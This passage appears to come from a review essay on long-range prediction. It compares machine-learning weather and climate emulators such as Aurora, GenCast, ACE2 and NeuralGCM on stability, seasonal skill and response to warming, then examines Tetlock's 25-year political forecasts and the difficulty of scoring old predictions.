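Lehmann and colleagues tested this by starting Aurora and AIFS from the weather of 1 January 2021 but entering the date as 1 June. Within days, both models replaced the January weather with June weather, then followed the seasons from June onwards. When the researchers kept the date fixed throughout a run, the seasons disappeared. They also trained a small Aurora without any date. It stayed stable but settled into a state with no seasons.

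In the real world, June sunlight in January wouldn't bring June weather within days, because the oceans take months to warm. The date substitutes for the slow variables that usually go with it, such as sea temperature and snow cover. It is a legitimate input for a forecast, since future dates are known. But part of the apparent long-range skill then comes from the calendar, and the date is a reliable substitute only as long as each June resembles the Junes in the training data.

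Climatology also uses the date, and it never becomes unstable or loses the seasonal cycle. A model is worth running for two years only if it provides something climatology can't, such as realistic sequences of weather and the right frequency of extremes.

Aurora and SFNO seem to produce new weather. Lehmann and colleagues checked whether the models were replaying their training data by comparing each predicted state with the most similar real days at that time of year. A memorised state would be much closer to one real day than to any other, but the predicted states weren't. Five Aurora runs that started from pure noise also produced five different histories.

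The extremes were less accurate. The researchers compared the first four years of Aurora, SFNO and DLESyM rollouts with ERA5 in five regions. They counted how often a region's highest temperature passed the threshold for the hottest tenth of past readings. The models produced 0.7 to 1.1 times as many of these hot events as appear in ERA5, and usually too few. Aurora and DLESyM also made the hot events too mild. Estimates of dangerous heatwave risk based on these runs would often be too low.

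### Forecasting a winter from November

Seasonal forecasts are a harder test, because a model has to predict how a particular winter will differ from an average one. In *Seasonal forecasting using the GenCast probabilistic machine learning model*, Antonio, Strommen and Christensen (2025) ran GenCast, a Google DeepMind model trained on 12-hour steps, for four months. GenCast is a generative model, like MeLISA, so they ran it 20 times from each 1 November and compared the winter averages with those of SEAS5, the European weather centre's physics-based seasonal system.

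GenCast, as the researchers used it, can't predict the ocean months ahead, so they had to supply sea surface temperatures. In the first set-up, they assumed that the departure from normal on 1 November would last all winter. If part of the Pacific was 1°C warmer than usual for early November, they kept it 1°C warmer than usual until the end of February. This uses only information that a forecaster would have at the time. In the second set-up, they supplied the sea temperatures that actually occurred, which tests the model's atmosphere but is not a real forecast.

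The peer-reviewed version by Antonio and colleagues (2026) covers 30 winters. It measures how closely the predicted ups and downs from winter to winter match the real ones, after removing the long-term trend. A correlation of 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation:

| Winter average | GenCast, November sea departures | SEAS5 | GenCast, real sea temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air temperature, tropics | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
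| Air temperature, north of the tropics | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Air temperature, south of the tropics | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Pressure, tropics | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Pressure, north of the tropics | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Pressure, south of the tropics | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Rain and snow, tropics | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Rain and snow, north of the tropics | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

This is impressive for a model trained only to predict the next 12 hours. The real forecasts were clearly worse than SEAS5's in the tropics. In the north the two were about equal, though partly because neither was very good.

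Tests over 20 or 30 winters can settle little about how well models forecast the North Atlantic Oscillation, the difference in air pressure between the Azores and Iceland that strongly affects how mild or cold a European winter is. In the original 20-year test, GenCast's forecasts had a correlation of 0.37 with the real index, compared with 0.25 for SEAS5, and only GenCast's was statistically significant. When the researchers added ten earlier winters, the correlations fell to 0.27 and 0.20, and neither was significant. A correlation of 0.27 over 30 winters has a standard error of about 0.17, so the gap of 0.07 is very little evidence that GenCast is better. The correlation also depends on the number of runs, and SEAS5 has reached 0.43 when forecasters used all 51 of its runs instead of 20. Antonio and colleagues sensibly conclude only that the two systems perform comparably.

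GenCast's probabilities were less useful than its averages. The first version of the study found that GenCast was overconfident about winter temperatures when it used the November sea departures. In the longer test, its probabilities of an unusually warm or cold winter were hardly better than climatology. With the real sea temperatures, they became about as reliable as those of SEAS5. The November departures probably gave worse results because all 20 runs used the same assumed ocean. If the ocean then changed unexpectedly, all 20 would be wrong together, and the spread between them would not reflect that uncertainty. GenCast's estimate of the uncertainty in the atmosphere seems to have transferred well from 12 hours to four months, but the runs did not include uncertainty about the ocean.

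### ACE2 and the winter of 2009/10

Chris Kent and colleagues at the Met Office, Britain's weather service, ran a similar test with ACE2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) that takes six-hour steps. They also assumed that sea temperature and sea ice would stay as far from normal as they were at the start of the forecast. According to the Met Office's *Machine learning model demonstrates promising seasonal forecasting capability*, ACE2's correlation with the North Atlantic index over 23 winters was just under 0.5, within the 0.3 to 0.6 typical of physics-based models. Across the globe it was generally somewhat less skilful than the Met Office's own system, but according to Ai2's *New applications of ACE2*, it needs only about a thousandth as much computing. With 20 runs each over nearly the same winters, ACE2 scored 0.42 and GenCast 0.35.

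ACE2 predicted the winter of 2009/10 poorly, when the North Atlantic index was the lowest on record and Britain had one of its coldest winters. Adam Scaife of the Met Office, who took part in the study, attributes this to the model's lack of underlying physics, which left it unable to predict conditions beyond its training data. But in GenCast's test, SEAS5, which does include the physics, predicted an index close to zero for that winter, while GenCast correctly predicted an unusually low one.

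The training data may explain the difference between the two learned models. GenCast's training data included that winter, but ACE2's did not; Lehmann and colleagues list its training years as 1940–1995, 2011–2019 and 2021–2022. Antonio and colleagues argue that GenCast's training years are still a fair test, because a four-month rollout produces states that were not in its training data. They also found no obvious drop in accuracy on the winters after its training ended. This is reasonable evidence that GenCast gained no large advantage from being tested on years it was trained on. It can't rule out an advantage in one extraordinary winter, and only about six later winters are available to check. ACE2's test is stricter in this respect, since 14 of its 23 winters fall entirely within the 1996–2010 gap in its training data.

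### What the sea temperatures contribute

GenCast was trained on 12-hour steps, but it responds to sea surface temperature, which changes slowly and has little effect on the weather over 12 hours. Antonio and colleagues examined its forecasts for the winter of 2015/16, when the tropical Pacific was unusually warm (El Niño), and for 2010/11, when it was unusually cool (La Niña). In both winters, GenCast's forecasts shifted rainfall to broadly the right places, including places far from the Pacific, such as South America and southern Africa. When GenCast was given November's departures from normal sea temperatures, it also put some rain in the wrong places, and most of these errors disappeared when it was given the real sea temperatures.

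This probably worked for the same reason as the forester's oaks. GenCast receives the sea temperature as an input, and its training data cover decades of warm and cool oceans in many parts of the world.

Singh, Brunstein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Skill and Stability of ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen under Multi-Decadal Climate Simulations*, explain why a model that takes short steps needs this kind of help. Their models predict tomorrow from the weather of today and yesterday. That is enough for a few days, but two days of weather contain too little information about the ocean to determine what happens years later. So at every step they also supply the monthly sea temperature and sea ice. Given this information, they argue, a model can learn one day at a time and still follow slow changes. Their models ran stably for 45 years, or about 16,500 steps, with a steady yearly cycle.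 (How well models like these reproduce warming is a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

Giving a model the real sea temperatures also inflates some of its scores. Air just above the sea has nearly the same temperature as the water, so GenCast was given most of the answer for air temperature there, and its correlation was close to 1 over much of the ocean. Air pressure is a fairer test because the model wasn't given it. The real sea temperatures raised the correlation for pressure only from 0.62 to 0.69 in the tropics and from 0.28 to 0.30 in the north.

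These tests show that a model trained on short steps can learn how the atmosphere responds to a given ocean. Assuming that the ocean's November departures from normal will last is sensible for one winter, because the ocean changes slowly, but not for more than a year or two. Beyond that, the forecast is only as good as the forecast of the ocean. *ACE2* (2025) notes that existing learned weather models weren't designed to show how they respond to outside conditions such as sea temperature, so ACE2 takes those conditions as inputs. Ai2 is now connecting ACE2 to Samudra, a learned emulator of the global ocean, so that the two can run forward together.

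### Why GenCast failed in one study and worked in the other

In the two-year test, GenCast's predictions of five variables blew up after 71 to 91 days. On the same schedule, a seasonal forecast starting on 1 November would have failed between 11 and 31 January, and the forecast for about half of each winter could have been nonsense. But Antonio and colleagues found useful skill and no obvious drift in the North Atlantic index.

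The two studies used different versions of GenCast. Lehmann and colleagues list it with a 0.25-degree grid, while Antonio and colleagues used the one-degree version because the larger one didn't fit on their hardware. The finer grid has 16 times as many points. The failures that Lehmann and colleagues traced began in patterns less than 250 km across. A one-degree grid can hardly represent patterns that small, so the coarser version may have lacked the scales at which the failures begin. But resolution can't fully explain stability across models, because the small Aurora models were stable on the 0.25-degree grid.

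The supplied sea temperatures probably also helped. Antonio and colleagues replaced GenCast's sea temperatures with realistic values at every step, which stopped errors in them from building up and kept pulling the air above towards a realistic state. A model that runs on its own predicted sea temperatures doesn't get this correction.

The studies also measured different things. A blow-up counts even if it affects only one small area, but a winter average over 20 runs and a large region could hide it. This difference can't fully explain the disagreement, because GenCast's planet-wide patterns also went wrong in the two-year test, after 79 to 105 days, and a failure that large should have damaged the seasonal forecasts.

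Resolution and sea temperatures are therefore the most likely causes, but the two studies differed in both, so we can't tell how much each mattered. Running the one-degree version without supplied sea temperatures, and the finer version with them, would separate their effects. The seasonal test stopped after four months, so the one-degree version may also fail in longer runs.

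## Climate models under conditions they were not trained on

A model that produces two years of realistic weather has reproduced the climate in its training data, but no run in today's climate can show whether London's Julys will become drier as carbon dioxide rises. To predict that, the model must respond correctly to changed conditions, even though nearly all the short steps it learned from come from one climate.

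*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight learned models from six research groups on the same test. The groups agreed to train only on the ERA5 reanalysis for 1979–2014. Each model then simulated the atmosphere five times from late 1978 to the end of 2024, which left 2015–2024 as a test period outside the training data. The organisers supplied the observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice throughout, so the models had to predict only the atmosphere. The groups also ran their models with the whole ocean surface 2°C warmer, and again with it 4°C warmer. For comparison, the study includes CM4, a physics-based climate model from the American agency NOAA.

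The eight entries contain fewer than eight separate designs, because two are versions of ArchesWeather and two are versions of NeuralGCM. Unlike the others, DLESyM had already been trained on 18 months of the test period, because its developers entered an existing version that had learned from data up to the middle of 2016. Most of the models advance by a day or less at a time, but MD-1.5 advances by a month. cBottle generates separate snapshots of weather to fit the sea temperatures it receives, rather than stepping through time.

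### Averages, trends and warmer oceans

The learned models' average climates were typically closer to ERA5 than CM4's was, although this comparison favours them, since they were trained on ERA5 and CM4's developers had not tuned CM4 to match ERA5. The learned models also reproduced most of the atmosphere's response to El Niño. Their day-to-day variation was too small for most variables other than rain, typically by 2% to 10%. Their errors tended to be larger in the test decade than in the training years, and most of the models made that decade too cold.

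Trends separated the models more clearly. Because the organisers supplied the sea temperatures, every model received most of the information about how much the planet's surface had warmed. Three of the designs still missed much of the extra warmth of 2015–2024, and the same three gave the strangest answers when the researchers warmed the ocean:

| Model | Warmth of 2015–2024 | Air temperature when the sea is 2°C or 4°C warmer |
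|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM | Reproduced fairly well | Rises with the sea, and more over land |
| DLESyM | Reproduced fairly well | Rises with the sea, and more over land |
| ArchesWeather (both versions) | Reproduced fairly well | Rises, but without the extra warming over land |
| ACE2.1 | Too cool | Rises too little over the sea and falls over land |
| cBottle | Too cool | Rises too little over the sea and falls over land |
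| MD-1.5 | Too cool | Rises too little over the sea and falls over land |

ACE2.1 and MD-1.5 already reproduced the warming poorly in their own training years. cBottle's problem appeared mainly in the test decade, so holding back those ten years was worthwhile. With only six designs, the match between the two columns could be partly luck, but it suggests that a poor record on recent warming can be a sign of problems in a much warmer world. A good record is a weaker guide, since ArchesWeather passed the ten-year test but then did not reproduce the extra warming over land.

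Nobody has observed an ocean that is 4°C warmer everywhere, so the warmed-ocean runs can't be checked against observations. Henn and colleagues compare them with physics-based models, though CM4 itself supplied only the 4°C run. Physicists have good reasons to expect land to warm more than the sea, partly because dry ground can't cool by evaporation as water can. A model in which the continents cool when the ocean warms is therefore almost certainly wrong. When models disagree about smaller things, such as exactly where rain increases, the experiment can't show which one is right.

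One possible cause of the cooling is the way developers fill in sea temperatures over land, which the networks need because they take a value at every point on the map. For cBottle, MD-1.5 and ArchesWeather, developers used a constant that stayed the same when the ocean warmed, so the networks received a map with a hot ocean and unchanged land. DLESyM instead received values interpolated from the surrounding ocean. These rose as the ocean warmed, which may have helped the model to warm the land. But Henn and colleagues point out that the filling doesn't explain all the results. ArchesWeather warmed the land despite its constant filling, while ACE2.1 cooled it without using any filling.

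### Why the models did not receive carbon dioxide

The organisers withheld the carbon dioxide level, the obvious input for a model of climate change. Carbon dioxide rose steadily during the training years, so its level reveals the date. About 363 parts per million, for example, identifies 1997, when one of the strongest El Niños on record developed. A network could learn to produce El Niño weather whenever it receives that number, which would improve its training score without teaching it anything about the effect of carbon dioxide. The memorised dates would not help it predict the climate at the higher levels of later decades.

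Withholding the input removes this shortcut, but then nobody can use the model to test what carbon dioxide does. Beucler and colleagues argue that a model for climate projection must, at a minimum, take influences such as greenhouse gases as inputs that users can change independently. Leaving carbon dioxide out also doesn't remove its effects from the data. Because the sea warmed as the gas accumulated, a network's learned response to sea temperature can include the effects of both.

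Henn and colleagues think the removal of carbon dioxide from the inputs probably explains ACE2.1's poor trend. An earlier version, ACE2, had that input and reproduced the historical warming. This doesn't count in ACE2's favor, though, because experiments at Ai2 show that models trained this way had not learned how carbon dioxide affects the climate.

### Two causes that rose together

Suppose S is how far the sea has warmed and C is how far carbon dioxide has risen, each as a fraction of its total rise over the record. If the two rose in step, S and C were equal throughout. A model that predicts the warming of the air as aS + bC then gives 1 unit by the end of the record, whether a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 or a = 0.4 and b = 0.6. But if the sea warms by the same amount while carbon dioxide stays constant, the first version predicts 0.9 and the second 0.4. The same problem arises for the path around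 a circle in the theorem by Göring and colleagues, with the circle's equation in place of S − C = 0. More years in which both rise together don't help to tell the two versions apart.

Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* by training emulators of SHiELD, a physics-based model of the atmosphere. They could run SHiELD under any conditions, so they could always check the emulators' predictions against SHiELD's own output, which may itself differ from the real atmosphere.

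The researchers started with two existing emulators. The *historical* one had learned from simulations of 1940–2020, driven by observed sea temperatures and carbon dioxide. In one test, they gave it the observed sea temperatures but held carbon dioxide at its 1979 level. Its near-surface air temperature rose by only about 0.3°C between 1980 and 2020, much less than in SHiELD. The emulator's warming depended too much on carbon dioxide and too little on sea temperature. In a second test, with the sea 4°C warmer and carbon dioxide unchanged, the air warmed only slightly over the ocean and cooled over land. The land warmed in SHiELD, so the cooling was an error.

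The *equilibrium* emulator was trained on simulations of three settled climates, with carbon dioxide at one, two and four times its 1997 level. The simulations included a slab ocean, a single layer of water that stores heat but has no currents. The emulator did well on a climate with three times the carbon dioxide, which was not in its training data. It also did reasonably well when carbon dioxide rose by 2% a year for 70 years, because the ocean's warming could roughly keep pace with that rise. It could therefore interpolate between climates as long as ocean temperature and carbon dioxide changed together.

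The researchers then abruptly quadrupled carbon dioxide. In SHiELD, the stratosphere cools by about 7.5°C over two months, while the lower atmosphere warms slowly because the sea beneath it takes years to heat up. The emulator had been trained on quadrupled carbon dioxide only above a warm sea. Its stratosphere finished adjusting in under 15 days, and its lower atmosphere reached the climate of a fully warmed world in roughly 90 days, although the sea had hardly changed. This warming had no source of heat, which violates energy conservation. The emulator's global rainfall also dropped at first by almost 1 millimetre a day, about ten times too much.

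### Breaking the link

To separate the two causes, Clark and colleagues ran nine new five-year simulations in SHiELD. In all nine the sea warmed by 1°C a year. Every 30 days the researchers drew a new carbon dioxide level at random, using

X = 2ⁿ·X₀,

where n is equally likely to be anything between −2 and 2, and X₀ is one, two or four times the 1997 level. The gas could therefore jump to anywhere between a quarter of the 1997 level and sixteen times that level, whatever the sea was doing. No such climate will ever exist, but these simulations contain many combinations that the older training data lacked, such as a warm sea under little carbon dioxide.

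An emulator trained on a mixture of historical, equilibrium and random simulations passed the tests that the older ones had failed. With the sea 4°C warmer, its map of the change in air temperature had a typical error of 0.22°C. After a quadrupling of carbon dioxide, its temperatures, rain and radiation changed at about the same pace as SHiELD's. Although it doesn't predict clouds, it reproduced the effect of the quick loss of cloud over the oceans on reflected sunlight. It was trained on 90 years of simulation, compared with about 132 for the historical emulator and 120 for the equilibrium one.

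Among other differences, the new emulator's training included rollouts of up to 20 six-hour steps, or five days, whereas the old emulators were trained on two steps. Comparing new with old therefore can't show which change helped. But Clark and colleagues also trained the same network, with the same rollout lengths and the same 90 years of data, on historical and equilibrium simulations alone. This version did better than the old emulators, but it still adjusted too quickly to quadrupled carbon dioxide. Ten simulated years later it had not reached the right climate, whereas the emulator trained with random carbon dioxide did reach it.

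Replacing 30 of the 90 years with more varied ones achieved what 30 more years of the usual kind did not, without a longer training horizon. Variety of conditions can matter more than length for learning how a system responds to its causes, and the forester's oaks worked for a similar reason.

The ten-year result shows impressive transfer from five-day training, but a simple physical calculation, the slab ocean, tracked the slowly changing sea temperature. The network only had to get the heat flow into and out of the water right, which it could learn from short steps.

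The remedy works only for emulating a simulation, because nobody can set the real Earth's carbon dioxide at random every 30 days, and the emulator reproduces the simulation's errors. It also covers only carbon dioxide. Methane and the fine particles called aerosols can each vary independently of carbon dioxide, so an emulator would need suitable training data for them as well.

Very long runs can still go wrong in ways that shorter tests don't reveal. The new emulator simulated four steady climates for a thousand years each and stayed stable in three. In the fourth, after 505 uneventful years, nearly all the water vanished from the simulated stratosphere within a year, and the planet then warmed by 1.6°C in about eight years. The researchers don't yet know why, though their checks suggest the random carbon dioxide data are not the main cause.

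### An ocean from 6,000 years ago

Subel and Zanna (2026), in *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, trained emulators of the full depth of the ocean, which had to learn the slow part of the climate themselves. The training data were about 290 years of pre-industrial climate simulated by the physics-based model CESM2. The emulators advanced one month at a time, and training used rollouts of four months, later extended to eight. Each emulator received the winds, the heat entering the sea surface and the sunlight, and predicted temperature and salinity.

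The researchers then gave the network the winds, heat and sunlight from a CESM2 simulation of the mid-Holocene, about 6,000 years ago, when a slight difference in Earth's orbit changed how sunlight was spread over the seasons. This is an easier test than a warming climate, because at most 0.01% of the mid-Holocene temperatures and salinities in any region lay outside the range in the training data, compared with up to 0.7% in a simulation of rising carbon dioxide. Any failure would therefore be hard to attribute to values outside that range.

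The emulator did well near the surface. Its predicted change in the tropical Pacific's seasons had a correlation of 0.84 with the change in CESM2. Down to 500 metres in the Pacific, the pattern of change in the seasonal range had a correlation of 0.87, but the predicted changes were only about two thirds as strong as they should have been. To see how much of this came directly from the inputs, the researchers trained a similar network that received only the surface conditions and had no memory of the ocean's state. Its correlation for the seasonal range was only 0.27, so the emulator must have learned something about how the ocean evolves.

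The long-term average was harder to predict. In the upper 200 metres, the map of predicted temperature changes had a correlation of 0.37 with the true one. Between 200 and 1,000 metres the correlation was 0.01, so the emulator had essentially no skill there. A second emulator, which trained on the mid-Holocene and had to predict the pre-industrial ocean, had correlations of 0.52 and 0.30 at the same depths. In CESM2, small imbalances accumulate over many decades and cool large parts of the ocean's interior. The emulators missed this cooling. Running them for longer wouldn't have fixed it, because their responses had stopped improving after about 75 of the 150 simulated years.

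One would expect this failure with a slow variable. The researchers had tried to prevent it by giving more weight in training to quantities that change little from month to month. That reduced errors in the climate the model was trained on but had little effect on its response to the new one.

The winds, heat and sunlight also acted almost independently in the emulator. When the researchers changed them one at a time and added up the responses, the sum had a correlation of 0.99 with the response to changing them all together. In the real ocean these influences can interact, especially near the poles, where sea ice responds to several of them at once. But CESM2 had not been run with one influence changed at a time, so Subel and Zanna can't tell how much of the emulator's error comes from treating them as nearly separate.

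### Which copy of the model to keep

Training a network produces many saved copies, or *checkpoints*, and developers usually choose the one with the lowest error on short forecasts of held-out data. This makes sense for weather forecasting, but it can lead them to choose the wrong checkpoint for climate. The moderate link between one-step error and seasonal error in the small Aurora models already suggested this.

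Beucler and colleagues report that the checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) with the best short-range loss may not have the best five-year climate. They recommend running long simulations during training and choosing the checkpoint by its climate statistics. Clark and colleagues did this with 24 five-year runs after each pass through the data. ACE2's training included eight five-year runs after each pass, to measure errors in the model's average climate. Running this many long simulations is practical because a learned model can simulate hundreds of years in a day.

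But the checkpoint with the best climate may not respond best to changed conditions. Subel and Zanna measured each checkpoint's error in the average ocean over a 100-year rollout in its training climate. Most checkpoints did similarly well, with errors between 0.18 and 0.36°C. Although this error measures long-run statistics, it didn't predict the checkpoints' skill on the other climate, which varied widely. In the Pacific, checkpoints with larger errors in the training climate tended, if anything, to respond better.

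In both training runs of the pre-industrial emulator, skill on the mid-Holocene plateaued early and later collapsed. The average correlation for the Pacific response fell from between 0.44 and 0.70 to 0.21 in one run and 0.12 in the other. A developer who monitored skill only on the training climate would have had little reason to stop training before the collapse.

Subel and Zanna noticed the collapse because they had the mid-Holocene answers, and they used that knowledge to choose an early checkpoint for their main results. The scores for that emulator therefore somewhat overstate what a developer without the answers would achieve. They say they did not pick the best checkpoint for any region, and the chosen checkpoint's Pacific correlation of 0.44 was at the bottom of the range for early checkpoints.

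### Building in the physics

If data from one climate can't determine how another will behave, developers can supply some of the missing knowledge by building physical equations into the model. Google's NeuralGCM solves the standard equations for the motion of air and uses neural networks for processes too small for its grid, such as cloud formation. The Climate Modeling Alliance (CliMA) takes a similar approach to the atmosphere, ocean and land.

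Beucler and colleagues, who include developers of both CliMA and ACE, explain why this should help with carbon dioxide. Clouds respond both to warming and directly to carbon dioxide, and temperature and carbon dioxide have increased together in every observation we have. CliMA uses known physics to calculate how carbon dioxide absorbs and emits radiation, so it doesn't need data to separate that effect from the effect of warming. Its equations also conserve mass and energy, so it can't create heat without a source.

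CliMA's developers use networks for processes that vary enough in today's climate for a network to learn them. The depth of snow and the amount of sunlight it reflects, for example, depend on temperature, humidity and snowfall in complicated ways, but the present climate already includes snow in Arctic winters and on mild hillsides. The snow conditions of a warmer future plausibly all exist somewhere today, so a network can learn from them.

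CliMA's developers also train it differently, adjusting the learned parts until long-run averages, such as cloud cover, match satellite measurements, instead of scoring predictions of the next state of the weather. Short forecasts still helped the team find faults. When it entered a contest for forecasts several weeks ahead, it found that a crude starting state for sea ice and errors in the treatment of atmospheric waves visibly worsened its forecasts within about a week. Many of the fixes went into the climate model.

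The evidence that built-in physics improves a model's response to warming is encouraging but limited. NeuralGCM, which has a physical core, was one of the two designs in AIMIP that warmed the land more than the sea. The other, DLESyM, is purely a neural network, so a physical core isn't necessary for this result.

The ACE experiments also show that enforcing a single physical law may not be enough. When Clark and colleagues forced an emulator to conserve the planet's total energy, its false jump after the quadrupling of carbon dioxide became slower but didn't go away. The constraint applies only to the total, so the individual flows of heat can still be wrong. Once the training data included random carbon dioxide levels, the emulator roughly conserved energy even without the constraint.

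Built-in physics doesn't guarantee a stable run either. In earlier NeuralGCM tests, only 22 of 37 runs were stable for 40 years. The newer versions in AIMIP produced five complete runs of 46 years, but five runs are too few to show that the problem is gone.

Physics-based models can't settle whether a hybrid model is right about an unobserved climate, because they are equally unverified there. Much of their disagreement about future warming comes from clouds and the small-scale air movements that feed them, the same processes that hybrid models represent with a neural network. A hybrid's response to carbon dioxide is therefore most reliable where it follows from radiation and the conservation of energy, and least reliable where it depends on how clouds will change. Physics-based models are also least reliable as a check on those cloud changes.

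## Human and statistical forecasts whose outcomes have since arrived

People made predictions decades ahead long before machine learning, and some of those predictions can now be checked, unlike predictions about the climate of 2100. Many concern wars, borders or technology, for which nobody has reliable equations to build into a model. Were the forecasters and methods that were accurate over a few years also accurate over decades?

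### Why old forecasts provide so little evidence

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, investigated how accurate forecasts at least ten years ahead tend to be. He worked for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that wanted to know how much to rely on such forecasts. He looked for studies that had systematically scored large collections of old forecasts, but found only a few, all with serious flaws. He considered scoring some forecasts himself but decided the results wouldn't be worth the effort. He then commissioned the researchers behind one of the more transparent studies to score a new set of long-range forecasts, but those results were also hard to learn from.

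Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. A 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988 can't be scored without deciding what counts as reliable. Other forecasts were precise but lacked good data to check them against, such as a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 can be scored as wrong, because the level in 2000 was about 370.

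Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Without a simple baseline for comparison, a good score may only mean the questions were easy. For example, a forecaster in 2019 could easily have predicted that the world would still have more than five billion people in 2029.

Differences in difficulty also distort comparisons between horizons. Suppose a region has a 0.1% chance of a large earthquake each day, and a forecaster knows only this. Asked whether an earthquake will strike within a year, she says 31%. If none has struck with 30 days left, she says 3%. Her expected squared error falls from 0.21 to 0.03, although she knows no more about the coming month than she did about the whole year. A chart of her accuracy would make her look much better at predicting the near future.

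Muehlhauser thought the best available evidence came from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who had collected precise, numerical forecasts from political experts since the 1980s. But when Tetlock published his main results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due, and the "long-term" forecasts in those results were mostly for three to five years ahead. People sometimes cite these results as evidence that the accuracy of expert predictions declines towards chance after five years, but Muehlhauser checked the figures and found a smaller decline than he had assumed.

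### Bombs and borders after 25 years

Tetlock's 25-year forecasts from 1997 came due in 2022. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored them along with a smaller set from 1988.

Thirteen forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 judged how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to become a declared nuclear power, with a test explosion as proof, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a region would secede or a border would move. The researchers chose these slow-changing outcomes to give the forecasters a fair chance. They avoided questions that were hopeless, such as who will be president of the United States in 25 years, or too easy, such as whether Iceland will have nuclear weapons.

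The researchers counted 15 of the forecasters as experts on nuclear weapons and nine of the 1997 group as experts on borders. They scored each forecast by its squared distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is a perfect score, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Of the two baselines, one always predicts no change, and the other gives every country the rate at which the events actually occurred, which no forecaster could have known in advance.

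| Question and horizon | No change | True frequency | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Every group beat both baselines at 10 and 25 years. The nuclear experts had given the countries that went nuclear within 25 years an average 72% chance of doing so, compared with 9% from the others. So some political events can be forecast 25 years ahead, which sceptics had denied.

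The errors grow with the horizon partly because more countries change over 25 years than over five, so there is more to get wrong. Comparing each score with the true-frequency baseline roughly corrects for this. The nuclear experts' error was about a third of the baseline's at 10 years and about half at 25. On borders, forecasters' error rose from about two thirds of the baseline's at 10 years to nearly 90% at 25, so they lost most of their advantage.

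But these results depend on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, the first two in 1998 and the third in 2006. The researchers counted each starting year and horizon separately, which gave them 126 nuclear questions. The event happened in only ten of these, five of them about Pakistan. The significance tests overstate the strength of the evidence because they treat all 126 questions as independent, although a single nuclear explosion could settle several at once. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could only choose multiples of 10%, so 65% of their answers were zero.

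### Did early accuracy predict later accuracy?

The experts were slightly ahead on nuclear weapons at five years and well ahead at 25, but they had no advantage on borders at either range. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that forecasters who do well early lose accuracy more slowly afterwards. If so, short-range records would help in choosing long-range forecasters.

However, some of this link arises simply because the forecasts are cumulative. Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests fell within the 5-year, 10-year and 25-year forecasts made in 1997. Someone who gave Pakistan 80% over five years had to give it at least 80% over the longer periods, and therefore did well on all three. A cleaner test would exclude countries that had already changed by the fifth year, but that would leave North Korea as the only nuclear event from the 1997 forecasts.

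Tetlock and colleagues also fitted a curve to the scores at the three horizons and extended it to 100 years. On this curve, the nuclear experts would still score much better than someone who always says 50%, but that is easy when the events are this rare. Three points are too few to tell whether the curve has the right shape. It eventually approaches 1, the worst possible score, although a forecaster who knows nothing can get 0.25 by always saying 50%.

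In a comment on Muehlhauser's review, one reader suggested focusing on calibration instead. If a forecaster is calibrated, the expected squared error of a forecast f is f(1 − f), so we can calculate this error before any outcome arrives. It is 0.09 for a forecast of 10% or 90%, and 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. This depends on people staying calibrated at long range, and the reader was fairly optimistic that they do.

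Tetlock's data support some of this optimism. With all horizons pooled, poor calibration contributed only 2% to 6% of each group's error, and the rest came from not knowing which countries would change. But at 25 years, the nuclear forecasts were on average six percentage points too high, for events that happened 12% of the time. That is a large error for a decision that depends on the size of a small risk.

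### Chaining five-year forecasts together

A forecaster can also make a long-range forecast by a kind of rollout. If an event has probability f in each five-year period, and the periods are independent, its probability over T periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T.

If the risk stays constant, a 20% chance of an event within five years becomes 36% within ten and 67% within 25. Tetlock and colleagues applied this formula to each person's five-year forecast and compared the results with that person's longer forecasts. The average gap was eight percentage points. When people's five-year forecasts were 10% or higher, their longer forecasts were mostly lower than the formula's results, and the nuclear experts' forecasts came closest to them.

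The researchers suspect that people stay too close to their first number. They may be right, but a well-informed forecaster can also have good reason to go lower than the formula. Suppose she thinks a country is equally likely to have no weapons programme or to have one with a 40% chance of success in every five-year period. Her five-year forecast is 20%, and her correct 25-year forecast is half of 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 46%. The formula gives 67% because it leaves out what she would learn along the way, since each five-year period without a test would make it more likely that there is no programme. A correct short-range forecast therefore doesn't determine the correct long-range one.

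Forecasts of nuclear war show another limit of track records. In 1997, the nuclear experts put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat at 5% within ten years and 11% within 25. The other forecasters said 13% and 18%. No such attack occurred, so the experts scored better. But for the next 100 years, the experts said 40% and the others 42%, so the experts' better record doesn't help us choose between the two forecasts. And if an attack had occurred in the first ten years, the experts would have scored worse than the others, at 0.85 against 0.73.

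### Near-term accuracy and beliefs about 2100

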